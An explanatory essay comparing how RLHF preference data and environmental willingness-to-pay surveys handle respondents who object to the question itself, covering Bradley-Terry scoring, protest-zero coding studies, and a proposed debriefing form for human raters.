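# Handling raters who reject the question in human feedback data

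## How raters' choices and survey answers are turned into numbers

Human feedback data are records of people's judgments about an AI system's output. Usually, a developer shows a rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeler") two answers to the same request, asks which is better, and trains the system to produce more of what raters choose. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some raters object to the question itself, for instance because they think neither answer should exist. They usually have to choose one anyway, and the data then show an ordinary preference.

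Environmental economists have worked on a closely related problem since the 1980s. Their surveys ask what people would pay for clean water or the survival of a species, and some respondents answer zero to protest the question. Economists have written a great deal about these zeros, but few researchers have directly measured objection among raters. Much of what we can say about raters therefore has to be inferred from the surveys, and those inferences are reliable only to the extent that the two procedures are similar.

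### From a choice between two texts to a score

Developers use comparisons when no program can check an answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public set of some 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story. A computer cannot mark the story's pace and plot right or wrong as it can a sum. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

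Anthropic described a typical set-up in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In a second version, for red-teaming (provoking a model into bad behaviour to study it), the worker picked the more harmful reply. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was, but Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as wins and losses of equal weight.

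Interfaces differ in how many grades of preference they offer and whether they allow a tie, but almost everyone trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected text, according to Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers makes 36 pairs.

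To get from wins and losses to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every text a score, r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers text A to text B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Christiano, Leike and colleagues drew that comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which applied the formula to people's choices between one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

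The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the gap in scores from raters' choices. If 60 of 100 raters choose A and 40 choose B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The gap in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(1.5), which is about 0.41. A 90 to 10 split would give ln(9), or about 2.2.

In training, a computer finds such gaps by minimising a penalty. For each choice, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the text the rater picked. With the 60 to 40 split, the total penalty over the hundred choices is 69.3 for a gap of zero, 71.3 for a gap of 1, and 67.3, the minimum, for a gap of 0.41. Statisticians call this fitting by maximum likelihood.

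*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding ten points to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. OpenAI had to set one by convention, shifting the scores until answers written by its own raters averaged zero. A 60 to 40 split yields a gap of 0.41 whether both replies are excellent or both are dreadful, and the comparisons contain no information to distinguish the two cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, therefore calls the result "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

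The formula also has to account for the 40 raters who chose the other text. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that does so. It assumes that each text has a single true value, and that each rater adds a private bias to each text's value and picks the text with the higher total. The differences between those biases are assumed to follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. The bias includes the effects of taste, haste and misreading. It would also include any objection to the question, because the formula has no other term for it.

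So far, only texts that somebody has compared have scores. That is enough for ranking whole AI systems. Sun and colleagues cite a public voting site that had gathered 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate a score for each one directly. In training data, however, a given reply typically appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as replies. A developer also needs scores for replies that the system has not yet written.

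Raters' choices are used to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The network converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represent its features, and computes the score from that list. Training adjusts the network so that chosen texts score above rejected ones. Because the score depends on features, texts with similar features get similar scores, including texts that no rater has seen. OpenAI trained its reward model for InstructGPT on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It then had InstructGPT answer other prompts that had no human labels, scored the answers with the reward model, and adjusted InstructGPT towards higher scores. One rater's choice can therefore influence how the finished system replies to requests that have little to do with the original prompt.

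### From a survey answer to a sum of money

Contingent valuation is a survey method for finding out what people would pay for something that has no market price. Economists use it because people may value a wilderness they will never visit, and that value is hard to infer from what they buy. The method's validity is disputed. In 1993, a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow accepted it for assessing environmental damage, subject to numerous conditions. Breedlove reported in *Natural Resources* (1999) that critics regard the measurements as too weak to rely on.

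The survey is meant to measure willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give up for the good. Most of the questionnaire sets up the question about money. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, describe the usual order. The survey opens with an introduction and some questions about what the respondent already knows. It then presents the scenario, which covers what a proposed programme would do, who would carry it out, how people would pay, and what will happen if nobody acts. The question about money comes next, followed by debriefing questions about how respondents understood the scenario and why they answered as they did. The survey closes with questions about age, income and other personal characteristics.

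The payment vehicle is the way the money would be collected, such as a tax, an entry fee or a donation, and it is part of what people are valuing. Someone may support an eagle reserve at $20 a year through a park fee but oppose it at the same price through a water bill. Carson and Hanemann hold that no value for the reserve exists apart from terms like these. They also argue that truthful answers require a compulsory vehicle, under which people must pay if the programme goes ahead, however they answered. But compulsion tends to provoke the sharpest protests.

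An open question asks directly, "What is the most you would be willing to pay?" If five households bid $0, $0, $10, $20 and $70, the mean WTP is $20 and the median, the middle bid, is $10. But many people find the question hard to answer, and some have a reason to understate their value. A respondent who values the programme, but at less than she expects to pay for it, does best to bid zero. Carson and Hanemann note that open questions nearly always produce many zeros and hardly any very small positive bids, which makes it unlikely that all the zeros are sincere.

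The alternative is to name a price and ask for a yes or a no, a format Bishop and Heberlein introduced in 1979. Researchers randomly assign different prices to different respondents. Each answer shows only whether that person's willingness to pay (WTP) is above or below the price, so the researcher needs many more respondents for the same precision. But the question resembles a vote on a ballot measure, and under the right conditions a respondent gains nothing by misreporting.

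Suppose that 70 per cent say yes at $10, 50 per cent at $25 and 20 per cent at $50. The median WTP is $25, the price at which the sample splits evenly. For the mean, a cautious analyst credits people with no more than they have agreed to. The 20 per cent who accept $50 count as $50 each, the next 30 per cent as $25, the next 20 per cent as $10 and the remaining 30 per cent as nothing, which comes to $19.50. That is a lower bound. Analysts who want more from the data fit a curve:

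P(yes at price A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βA)))

Here α is the appeal of the programme if it were free, and β is how much each extra dollar reduces that appeal. Values of 1.4 and 0.056 reproduce the three percentages almost exactly. The median is α/β, again $25. The mean is the area under the curve from a price of zero upwards, which is about $29. The same answers therefore support a mean of $19.50 or $29, depending on what one assumes about prices that nobody asked about, while the median barely changes.

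Whether to report the mean or the median depends on how the figure will be used. Multiplying the mean by the population gives the total benefit, which a government can compare with the cost of the programme. The median is the highest price that half the population would vote for. Carson and Hanemann call the choice between the two a value judgment.

The curve is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the programme at price A replacing one text and "pay nothing, get nothing" replacing the other. The difference between their scores is α − βA. Carson and Hanemann likewise describe the yes-or-no question as a special case of paired comparison. It is a special case because one side of the pair is always the status quo.

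### The assumption behind both

Each procedure treats every recorded answer as a preference from someone who accepts the question. The analyst assumes that a respondent accepts the idea of paying for eagles in this way and has either reported an amount or weighed the stated price. The developer assumes that a rater accepts the task of picking the better reply and has picked it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide the developer's view into three assumptions: people have preferences about the responses, the task captures those preferences, and combining many answers recovers the signal when raters disagree. They think this is a fair approximation where one response is plainly better, but a poor one for contested judgments about values. Their experiments cover raters who answer inconsistently, not raters who object to the question, but the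 first two assumptions fail for objectors too.

Suppose a survey asks a woman who has watched eagles on the same river for thirty years how much extra tax she would pay to protect their nests. She would be appalled to lose the eagles, but she writes $0 because she believes living creatures should not carry a price. Her neighbour, who has no interest in birds, also writes $0. Economists call her answer a protest zero and his a true zero, but both count as $0 when the mean is calculated.

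A rater might be shown a request for a text message that will frighten a former partner into answering the phone. Both replies supply one, A clumsily and B fluently. The rater thinks neither should have been written, but the screen only lets him choose A or B, so he picks B because it is at least grammatical. His choice is recorded as "B over A", just as it would be if he had admired B. Training then raises B's score relative to A's. It cannot use the comparison to lower both scores, because the formula contains only the difference between them.

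Other interfaces give raters more room to object. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the database. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on anonymous models, has buttons for A, B, a tie and "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Wang and colleagues had three to five raters judge each pair, offered them the option "Neither response is valid", and discarded the pair if even one rater chose it. OpenAI had its raters flag answers that were inappropriate for a customer assistant, but used only the rankings to train the reward model.

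Without such an exit, the two fields face different problems. When survey bids are open, an analyst can count the zeros, including the eagle watcher's, and ask the people who gave them what they meant. In a yes-or-no survey, her "no" at $25 looks like anyone else's, but it still lets her decline and keep the status quo. A rater who must choose between two texts has no answer that looks like a refusal. An unusual choice doesn't identify him either. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so choices against the majority are common.

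## What it means to reject the question

A person rejects a question when disagreement with its terms causes their answer, so the answer would change if the terms changed while the things compared stayed the same. Disliking the question is not enough, because a respondent can complain about a survey and still report honestly what eagles are worth to them.

The things compared might be a river with and without eagles, or two replies to the same request. The terms are everything else in the question, including how people would pay, who would run the programme, which answers the form allows, what standard a rater should apply, and what the answers are for.

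The eagle watcher objects to pricing living creatures. If the researcher instead asked her whether the county should protect the nests or repair a footbridge, without mentioning prices, she would choose the nests, while her indifferent neighbour would choose the footbridge. The eagles are the same in both questions, but the second does not ask her to price them.

Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012), in *‘When to Take “No” for an Answer’?*, came close to running this test. They asked people in Britain what they would pay, through income tax, to expand the world's network of protected areas by 30 per cent, and in a second survey asked households around London what they would add to their water bills for a more reliable supply. Because many people distrust the governments that would run the parks or the companies that send the bills, the researchers wrote half a page of text inviting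 respondents to set such worries aside. Protest zeros fell by about a third in both surveys, although the parks and the water supply on offer had not changed. Most protests remained, perhaps because the text addressed only some worries. Atkinson and colleagues also warn that the new answers need scrutiny, since respondents may give way to an appeal without changing their minds.

An answer can also change with the terms even when nobody disagrees. A pensioner who cannot afford to pay $20 in January might be able to make four payments of $5, but he does not disagree with the question. The definition therefore requires disagreement to cause the answer.

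An objection can also produce a bid above zero. *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019) reports a survey about animal welfare in which only 8 per cent out of the 32 per cent who protested had a willingness to pay of zero. Someone who thinks farmers should bear the cost might bid $5 when better conditions for the animals are worth $30 to her. Her $5 reflects the terms as much as the eagle watcher's $0 does, but it is harder to recognise as a protest.

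The definition depends on separating the terms from the things compared, and economists disagree about where to draw the line. *Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation* (Jorgensen, Syme and colleagues, 1999) describes one view, that the meaning of "protest" depends on whether the researcher thinks of the survey as a market or a referendum. In a referendum, the tax is part of the package, so a "no" from someone who hates the tax is an ordinary vote. If the survey stands in for a market in eagles, the same "no" doesn't show what the eagles are worth to that person. Carson and Hanemann's position that the reserve has no value apart from terms such as the payment vehicle favours the referendum view.

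Where to draw the line between rejecting the question and answering it depends on what the analyst wants to learn. An analyst forecasting a vote on a water levy should count every "no" as a "no", whatever the reason. One who wants to learn how much people care about the nests has to treat some of those same answers as rejections of the question.

### Three reasons for writing zero

A true zero can come from someone who is indifferent to the good, like the neighbour, or from someone who cares about it but would give up nothing for it. A protest zero, like the eagle watcher's, comes from someone who objects to the survey's terms. Atkinson and colleagues add that the protester must truly value the good. That condition is hard to check, because a man who refuses on principle to price wildlife might also not care about eagles. His zero would then be accurate, but an analyst who reads only his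 stated reason could not know that.

Scenario rejection means not accepting the situation described. Suppose a third neighbour loves the eagles and has no objection to the tax, but also writes $0 because she believes the proposed nest guards will not stop egg thieves. Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009), in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, point out that such a person may still value the programme if it were guaranteed to work. In their survey about blood tests that would reduce the risk of major illnesses, they treated "I did not believe the programs would work" as a sign of scenario rejection.

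Researchers often classify this neighbour's response as a "protest". Both women have rejected the question, since each would answer differently if its terms changed, but the eagle watcher finds one of the terms unacceptable, while her neighbour thinks one is false. Good evidence about nest guards might therefore persuade the neighbour, but it would not change the eagle watcher's response.

People can also change the scenario without saying so and then answer in good faith, which Cameron and colleagues call scenario adjustment. In their example, a man reads in a survey that he faces heart disease from the age of seventy. Heart disease runs in his family from the age of fifty, so he values the programme as though its benefits would start twenty years sooner, and his answer is a real valuation of a different programme. A rater does much the same when they disbelieve a user who claims to be a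 nurse asking about drug doses, and judge both replies as advice to a teenager.

### What people object to

The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* divides a survey scenario into the change on offer, the market the researcher constructs around it, and the method of payment. A respondent who dislikes the change has a preference about the good, while one who rejects the question objects to the market, the method of payment, or the idea of stating a price at all.

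*Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies* (Rankin and Robinson, 2018) reviewed 38 willingness-to-pay studies, most of them about the environment or health, and collected many of the reasons respondents give for rejecting the question. Some respondents objected to the payment vehicle, meaning how the money would be collected. One supported a proposal but rejected a levy of any size, while another wanted taxes and licence fees, not donations, to pay for bald eagles in New England.

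Other respondents distrusted the institution that would spend the money, or thought that someone else should pay, such as polluters, water companies or the users of a service. Jorgensen, Wilson and Heberlein (2001), in *Fairness in the Contingent Valuation of Environmental Public Goods*, list similar complaints, including that people already pay enough and that government wastes money. The most basic objection is to pricing the good at all. Jorgensen and Syme, in *Protest responses and willingness to pay*, note that people may object to using willingness to pay as the measure of value, not just to a detail such as how the money would be collected.

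An answer can rest on strong principles without being a protest. In one study that Rankin and Robinson cite, a respondent would pay nothing to have folic acid added to flour because he opposed "universal additives in principle", and the researchers coded his answer as a true zero. In another, about an ambulance helicopter, a respondent refused on principle to pay more tax, and the researchers coded the answer as a protest. Both codes fit the definition, because the additive was the thing on offer and the tax was only a way of paying for the helicopter.

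Raters pay nothing, so these categories need adapting before anyone can apply them to feedback data. The five targets below adapt them by analogy and are not findings about raters.

A rater may object to the premise of the prompt. If a user asks why women make worse engineers and both replies offer explanations, the rater may want to say that the claim is false before he compares them. He may also object to both options, for example because he thinks nobody should write a message to frighten a former partner. Or he may object to the criterion. Told to pick the more "helpful" reply to a grieving user, he may understand that the developer means the more informative one and think this is the wrong standard. A rater who interprets "helpful" differently from the developer may not be objecting at all. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the word can mean informative to one rater, emotionally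 supportive to another and actionable to a third, and all three may accept the question as they understand it.

Fourth, a rater may object to judging such matters by ratings at all, which is the objection closest to the eagle watcher's complaint. He may have a firm view on which of two answers about abortion is better and still think that a company should not settle the matter by counting clicks. He might want doctors, priests or the public to decide, which resembles the survey complaint that the wrong people are paying. Finally, he may object to how the data will be used, for example because he does not want to help build a system that will replace his colleagues. The survey counterpart of this objection is distrust of the institution.

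### Telling an objection from other answers

Raters in many other states of mind can make the same click as raters who object to the question. The table gives one observation that would help to identify each state, assuming that the rater is free to decline the comparison.

| What lies behind the answer | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Tie: the replies seem equally good | Correcting one small flaw in A is enough to make the rater choose A |
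| Incomparability: each reply is better in its own way, and the rater cannot weigh one merit against the other | The small correction settles nothing, but a much better A wins |
| Two bad responses | The rater happily accepts a well-written third reply to the same request |
| Misunderstanding | The rater describes the task wrongly, and answers differently after an explanation |
| Carelessness | The rater also makes mistakes on pairs with an obvious answer |
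| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion | The choice varies from one day to the next, and the rater can give no reason for it |
| Strategic answering: the rater misreports to influence the result | The rater refuses to abstain, because abstaining gives up that influence |
| Minority preference | The rater could decline but still picks the unpopular reply, and explains what is better about it |

The rater who objects to the frightening message, by contrast, would keep declining however well someone rewrote the two replies. He would describe the task correctly, do well on ordinary pairs, and give the same reason if asked again a week later.

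Some economists use "protest" more broadly. Atkinson and colleagues include poor comprehension and free-riding among its causes. Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff (2010), in *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys*, instead follow the economist Kevin Boyle, who separates protesters from people who misunderstand the task or answer strategically. The definition here agrees with Boyle's, because a man who wants the eagles protected but bids zero in the hope that his neighbours will pay may think the tax is fair. Researchers also differ over how to class people who don't know why they chose to keep things as they were. Mørkbak and colleagues found that researchers had counted these people as protesters in some of the ten surveys they analysed but not in others, though not knowing is weak evidence of disagreement.

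A single answer will not always show whether a rater rejects the question, and repeated answers may not show it either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which suggests that there was no opinion to measure. But an objector who has to choose between two unacceptable replies may pick at random and give equally erratic answers. Ghafouri and colleagues treat stable answers, over time and across equivalent wordings, as a sign of a genuine preference, but an objection can be stable too. The eagle watcher will write $0 every year, however the researcher words the request for a price. Her consistency shows that she has a settled attitude, but not whether it is towards eagles or towards pricing them.

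A rater can also answer strategically because he objects to how the developer plans to use the data. He might choose the worse reply each time, hoping to spoil the model. Offering him a way to decline would not reveal his objection, since he does more damage by answering.

### Were the bird survey's codes right?

Much depended on such judgments in a survey of 645 Australians. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, Zander, Ainsworth and colleagues (2014) asked respondents whether they would pay a stated sum each year into a conservation fund for threatened birds. Anyone who rejected the sum could write in another. More than half, 353 people, would pay nothing, and the researchers sorted them by the reason each chose from a list.

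| Stated reason | People | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot afford to donate | 131 | True zero |
| Already donate to another cause | 112 | True zero |
| Would not donate to any fund like this | 39 | Protest |
| Taxes already support endangered birds | 21 | Protest |
| No answer | 21 | True zero |
| Support bird conservation in other ways | 20 | True zero |
| Other reasons | 8 | True zero |
| Already donate to a bird conservation fund | 1 | True zero |

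The code for "cannot afford" is right, given what the survey was meant to measure. Willingness to pay depends on what a person has to spend, and someone with no money to spare would pay nothing. Cameron and colleagues also count inability to pay as a legitimate economic reason for turning down a programme. But the code is weak evidence of how much these people care. Three quarters of them agreed that humans have a moral obligation to protect threatened birds.

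Some of the 131 may not have given their real reason, because "I can't afford it" is a polite way to end an awkward conversation. An analyst could also mistake a true zero for a protest. Mørkbak and colleagues suggest that people who are short of money may feel they ought to pay, and so give some other reason for their zero.

"Would not donate to any fund like this" is harder to classify. The question began "Of the money you might donate to any kind of cause". A person who never gives to charity has no such money, so zero is a correct answer to the question as worded. The protest code is right if he would pay for the birds through his taxes, because he then objects to the payment vehicle. If he is unwilling to pay in any form, his answer is a true zero.

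Zander and colleagues were surprised to find that 47 per cent of the people coded as protesters, about 28 of 60, would still pay for threatened birds in general. One would expect this of people who dislike the fund but not the birds. The result doesn't show whether the other 32 were coded correctly. A follow-up question about a compulsory tax would have helped to check. The researchers had avoided a tax in the main question because they feared that views about tax increases would get mixed up with views about birds, but asking for a donation instead drew objections to donating.

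The code for the 21 people who gave no reason has the least support, because silence isn't evidence of either kind of zero. As coded, protesters make up 17 per cent of those who would pay nothing. Counting the silent group as protesters, as some researchers do, would raise the figure to 23 per cent. One study in the Norwich review also coded an inability to pay as a protest, against the usual practice. If people who said they couldn't afford to pay were counted too, the same answers would put the figure at 60 per cent.

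Rankin and Robinson found no agreed rule for separating protests from true zeros. Most researchers count complaints about tax as protests and lack of money as a true zero, but they disagree on much else. Researchers in one study coded a true zero for a parent-to-be who could not put a price on something involving an unborn child. Those in another coded a protest for a respondent who refused to put a dollar value on bald eagles. Being unable to name a price may differ from refusing to, but neither answer shows that the good is worth nothing.

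Some codes look clearly wrong by the definition above. In a study about protecting old forests from fire, researchers coded "Fire is natural and benefits forest" as a protest. A respondent who believes this thinks the programme would do harm, and no other way of paying for it would change their mind. *Why rational agents report zero or negative WTPs in valuation experiments* makes a similar point with a theoretical model in which people with textbook preferences give answers that an analyst could mistake for protest or scenario rejection.

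### A rater who always picks the refusal

A rater may see many pairs in which one reply helps with a questionable request and the other declines it, and pick the refusal every time. He may be cautious and think the assistant should turn such requests down. Or he may object to the task and pick the refusal because it is the closest he can get to opting out, as $0 is for the eagle watcher.

When a rater chooses a refusal over another response, the choice looks like an ordinary preference because the refusal is one of the two texts compared. Training on it pushes the system towards declining, which a cautious rater wants but a rater who rejects the question may not. Such an objector may think that paid raters should not settle how an assistant discusses abortion, without wanting the assistant to avoid the subject.

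A developer could distinguish cautious raters from those who object to the task by adding a button that declines the comparison. Cautious raters would keep choosing the refusal because they want their vote to count, while objectors would probably press the button. Pairs of refusals, one courteous and one curt, would also help. A rater who cares about how the assistant declines can easily choose between them, but one who objects to the task has no more reason to answer than before.

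A rater's preference for refusals on harmless requests is weaker evidence that he rejects the question than it seems. If he prefers a refusal even when the user asks how to boil an egg, he is not showing caution in the usual sense, but he may sincerely believe that machines should not give advice. If so, he has accurately expressed a very unusual preference about what the assistant should do.

A rater whose motive is caution may still be rejecting the criterion. Suppose the instructions ask which reply is more helpful. The rater can see that the reply that complies is more helpful, but he picks the refusal because he does not think helpfulness should decide. He would make the same choice if asked which reply the assistant should give, so asking that instead would not reveal the disagreement. To reveal it, the developer would have to remove what the rater objects to, by asking which reply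 contains more of what the user wanted and promising not to train on the answer. The rater could then pick the reply that complies.

When a developer has only the rater's choices as evidence, caution is the better explanation for them. The developer can then take the rater's choice of an offered text at face value, without assuming that he had an unstated objection to the question.

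## Finding objectors by asking for reasons

The most direct way to tell a protest zero from a true zero is to ask the person why they wrote it. Economists do this with a debriefing question.

Suppose the eagle watcher and her indifferent neighbour have both just written $0. On the next page, each ticks the reason that fits best from a list. In a New England survey that Rankin and Robinson reviewed, one reason was "The bald eagle is not worth anything to me", which the neighbour would tick. Another was that eagles were important but the respondent refused to put a dollar value on them, which the eagle watcher would tick. The researcher decides which reasons count as protests, ideally before seeing any data, and here would code the neighbour's answer as a true zero and the eagle watcher's as a protest zero.

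Mørkbak and colleagues report that researchers normally show the list only to respondents who are unwilling to pay. These are the people who bid zero on an open question, say no to a yes-or-no question, or pick the status quo every time in a choice experiment, where respondents choose repeatedly between packages with different features and prices.

### How common protest is

The usual figure for how common protest answers are comes from *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010), which analysed 254 samples from 157 studies. On average, researchers had labelled about 18 per cent of answers as protests, and the highest share was 59 per cent. Rankin and Robinson cite several studies with rates of 50 to 73 per cent, but those are shares of the zero answers only.

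An average of this kind combines differences between respondents with differences between coding rules. In the ten surveys that Mørkbak and colleagues pooled, protest ranged from 3.1 per cent in a survey about safer chicken fillets to 55.7 per cent in one about protecting the North Sea coast from rising water. Some of that gap is probably real. People are used to paying for chicken, and protest was rarer for goods with a market even after the analysis allowed for age, income and question format. But the research teams also defined protesters differently. Meyerhoff and Liebe found that most studies did not adequately report how they had identified protests, so readers can seldom correct for this.

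### Asking people who were willing to pay

Frey and Pirscher showed how much the choice of definition matters within a single survey. In the winter of 2015–16, they surveyed Germans about farm animal welfare and asked nearly all of them for reasons, including those who were willing to pay. Most respondents came from a university mailing list. The sample was 1,335 people after excluding vegetarians and vegans, who do not buy meat.

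Four open questions asked how much extra respondents would pay for animal products if farmers treated the animals better. One gave the price of six eggs as €1.32 and asked how much more people would pay if farmers raised male chicks instead of killing them on their first day. The others concerned more space for pigs, more space for chickens, and pain relief for piglets during castration. Respondents chose the reasons for their bids from a list.

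| Reason (shortened) | Share of answers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare is important and I want to contribute fairly | 57.3% | Not protest |
| Other, in the respondent's own words | 17.4% | Depends on the text |
| This is a moral question that money cannot regulate | 8.1% | Protest |
| The government should deal with it, not me | 5.2% | Protest |
| Too difficult, or I need more information | 3.9% | Protest |
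| I guessed or invented the number | 3.8% | Not protest |
| Animal welfare is no goal for me | 1.7% | Not protest |
| I already pay enough for food | 1.1% | Not protest |
| I can expect animal welfare and should not pay for it | 1.0% | Protest |
| I already spend a lot on animal welfare initiatives | 0.3% | Not protest |
| It is unfair to ask me to pay | 0.2% | Protest |

Frey and Pirscher then counted the protesters in two ways. The usual definition required a protest reason and a zero bid on at least one of the four questions, and 8.7 per cent of respondents (116 people) met it. Without the zero bid requirement, 32.3 per cent (about 431 people) counted as protesters. A debriefing question shown only to people who bid zero would therefore have missed nearly three quarters of those who objected.

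The higher figure, 32.3 per cent, is the share of people who voiced an objection, and the share who rejected the question is probably lower. The figure includes anyone who gave a protest reason even once, whereas the five listed protest reasons make up only 18 per cent of the answers. About a fifth of that 18 per cent is "too difficult, or I need more information", which is not a disagreement with the question in the sense used here. The wider group of protesters also bid only slightly less than everyone else, offering on average 89 cents extra for the eggs, against €1.02, and €2.67 for the pork, against €3.01. These differences are statistically significant, but they are small enough that many of the protesters may have bid roughly what the improvement was worth to them.

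Only 1.7 to 3.3 per cent of the final sample left a bid blank, depending on the question, which is about how often people skipped questions on other subjects. However, roughly 1,000 of the 2,672 people who responded to the invitation never completed the survey, and some of them may have left because they objected. Nearly all the objectors who stayed wrote down a number. Developers who look for objectors only among skipped comparisons could therefore miss raters who object but answer anyway.

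Many protesters gave moral reasons. The statement that money cannot regulate a moral question accounted for 21 per cent of the reasons given by protesters who bid zero, and 15 per cent in the wider group. Others had an objection that the researchers had not thought to list. They did not want to pay for one improvement at a time, but said they would gladly pay around €10 for a guarantee that the animals were treated well in every respect. Their actual bids looked normal, so the researchers could tell that they disagreed with the question only from what they wrote in the free-text box.

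To see what kinds of people protest, Frey and Pirscher used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. Five groups fitted best:

- young, mostly female respondents with low incomes, who cared about animals and rarely protested
- mostly men, less altruistic and less concerned about the environment, who often protested
- older, better-paid respondents, many with children, who rarely protested
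- very altruistic respondents who made unusually high bids
- mostly female students who cared about animals, and who protested most of all.

So protest was common both in a group that cared little about animals and in one that cared a great deal, and a single category of "protesters" would put them together. The groups are only a rough guide, though, because protest was one of the variables used to form them, which made some difference in protest rates inevitable. It is also puzzling that, in the published figures, the older group had a 19 per cent chance of protesting with a zero bid but no chance of protesting under the wider definition, which should include zero-bid protests.

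The respondents came from a university mailing list and do not represent Germany. They were 32 years old on average, compared with 44 in the population, and only 37 per cent were men. Another sample might well give a figure far from 32.3 per cent. The comparison between the two definitions is more trustworthy, because both counts come from the same people. It also agrees with earlier surveys that found objections among people who were willing to pay. Rankin and Robinson recommend asking all respondents questions designed to detect protest.

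### Letting people give more than one reason

A list of reasons that lets people tick only one hides mixed motives. A survey about the Oder Delta in north-eastern Germany avoided this by having people rate each reason separately. Massenberg (2025), in *Economic valuation of a holistic rewilding approach in multifunctional landscapes*, asked 350 residents of the surrounding state to choose between future landscapes with features such as wetter peatland, bison or fewer pesticides. Each respondent made twelve choices, all of which included the status quo at no cost. The alternatives required a compulsory yearly payment into a landscape fund.

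Respondents who had chosen a change at least once then rated seventeen possible reasons for supporting it, while those who had picked the status quo all twelve times rated eight reasons for refusing. These included distrust of the fund, doubt that the payments would achieve anything, the view that money is the wrong means, and uncertainty about being able to afford it. Massenberg classed people in the second group as protesters if they gave any of the first three of these a "very high" influence on their decision. He excluded the 37 protesters, 11 per cent of the sample, from the estimates.

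All 37 said distrust of the fund had mattered at least partly. Doubts about whether the payments would work had mattered at least partly to 84 per cent, and the same share thought money was the wrong means. But 62 per cent also said they might not be able to afford the payment. If they could have ticked only one reason, some of these people might have chosen the budget one, and most researchers would then have recorded a true zero. Because each reason was rated separately, a reader can see the overlap and apply a different rule, such as leaving out anybody for whom money was the main obstacle.

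Like the usual procedure, this design does not identify supporters who doubt the scenario, because supporters rated only reasons for supporting the change. About 23 per cent of them did not count as a reason the belief that payments would make the project happen. Some may have doubted the scenario and paid anyway, but nobody asked them directly.

### A debriefing question for raters

A rating task has no zero bid to prompt the follow-up. The form below is a proposed adaptation of the method for raters, and a developer would need to pilot it.

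Suppose the rater picks B when he has to choose between two messages meant to frighten a former partner. He sees a question about his reasons only after he submits his choice, on a new page where he can tick every reason that applies and mark the main one.

| Reason shown to the rater | Code |
|---|---|
| One reply did the job better | Preference |
| I preferred the style or length of one reply | Preference |
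| The replies were about equally good | Tie |
| Each was better in a different way and I couldn't weigh them | Incomparability |
| Both were poor, but a good reply is possible | Two bad responses |
| The request or the instructions were unclear | Misunderstanding |
| I had no real opinion | Non-attitude |
| The request assumes something false or unfair | Objection to the premise |
| Neither reply should be given, however well written | Objection to both options |
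| The instructions use the wrong standard | Objection to the criterion |
| Ratings should not decide this | Objection to judging by ratings |
| I don't want my answer used for this purpose | Objection to the use of the data |
| Something else (please explain) | Two people read and code the text |

The ordinary reasons on the form matter as much as the objections. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement between raters into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks or response style. If the form had no box for an unclear request, a rater annoyed by one might tick the nearest objection instead.

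The developer then asks anyone who ticks an objection a second question, whether he would have answered differently or declined if he had been free to. A person rejects the question only if the disagreement affects his answer, so the coding rule counts an answer as a rejection if an objection is the main reason and the rater says it made a difference. The developer should also report a wider count of every answer with an objection ticked, since Frey and Pirscher's results show how much the two counts can differ. The rater in the example marks "Neither reply should be given" as his main reason and says he would have declined. His choice stays in the data as "B over A", labeled as a rejection.

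Asking for reasons after every comparison would be slow and expensive, so the developer can ask about all the unusual answers and a random sample of the ordinary ones. Suppose raters make 10,000 comparisons and decline 200 of them, and the developer asks for reasons for all 200 and for a random 490 of the other 9,800. Of the declined comparisons, 120 turn out to be rejections of the question, as do 49 (10 per cent) of the sampled ordinary answers. At that rate, there are about 980 rejections among all the ordinary answers and about 1,100 in total. If the developer had asked only about the declined comparisons, they would have found 120 of those 1,100.

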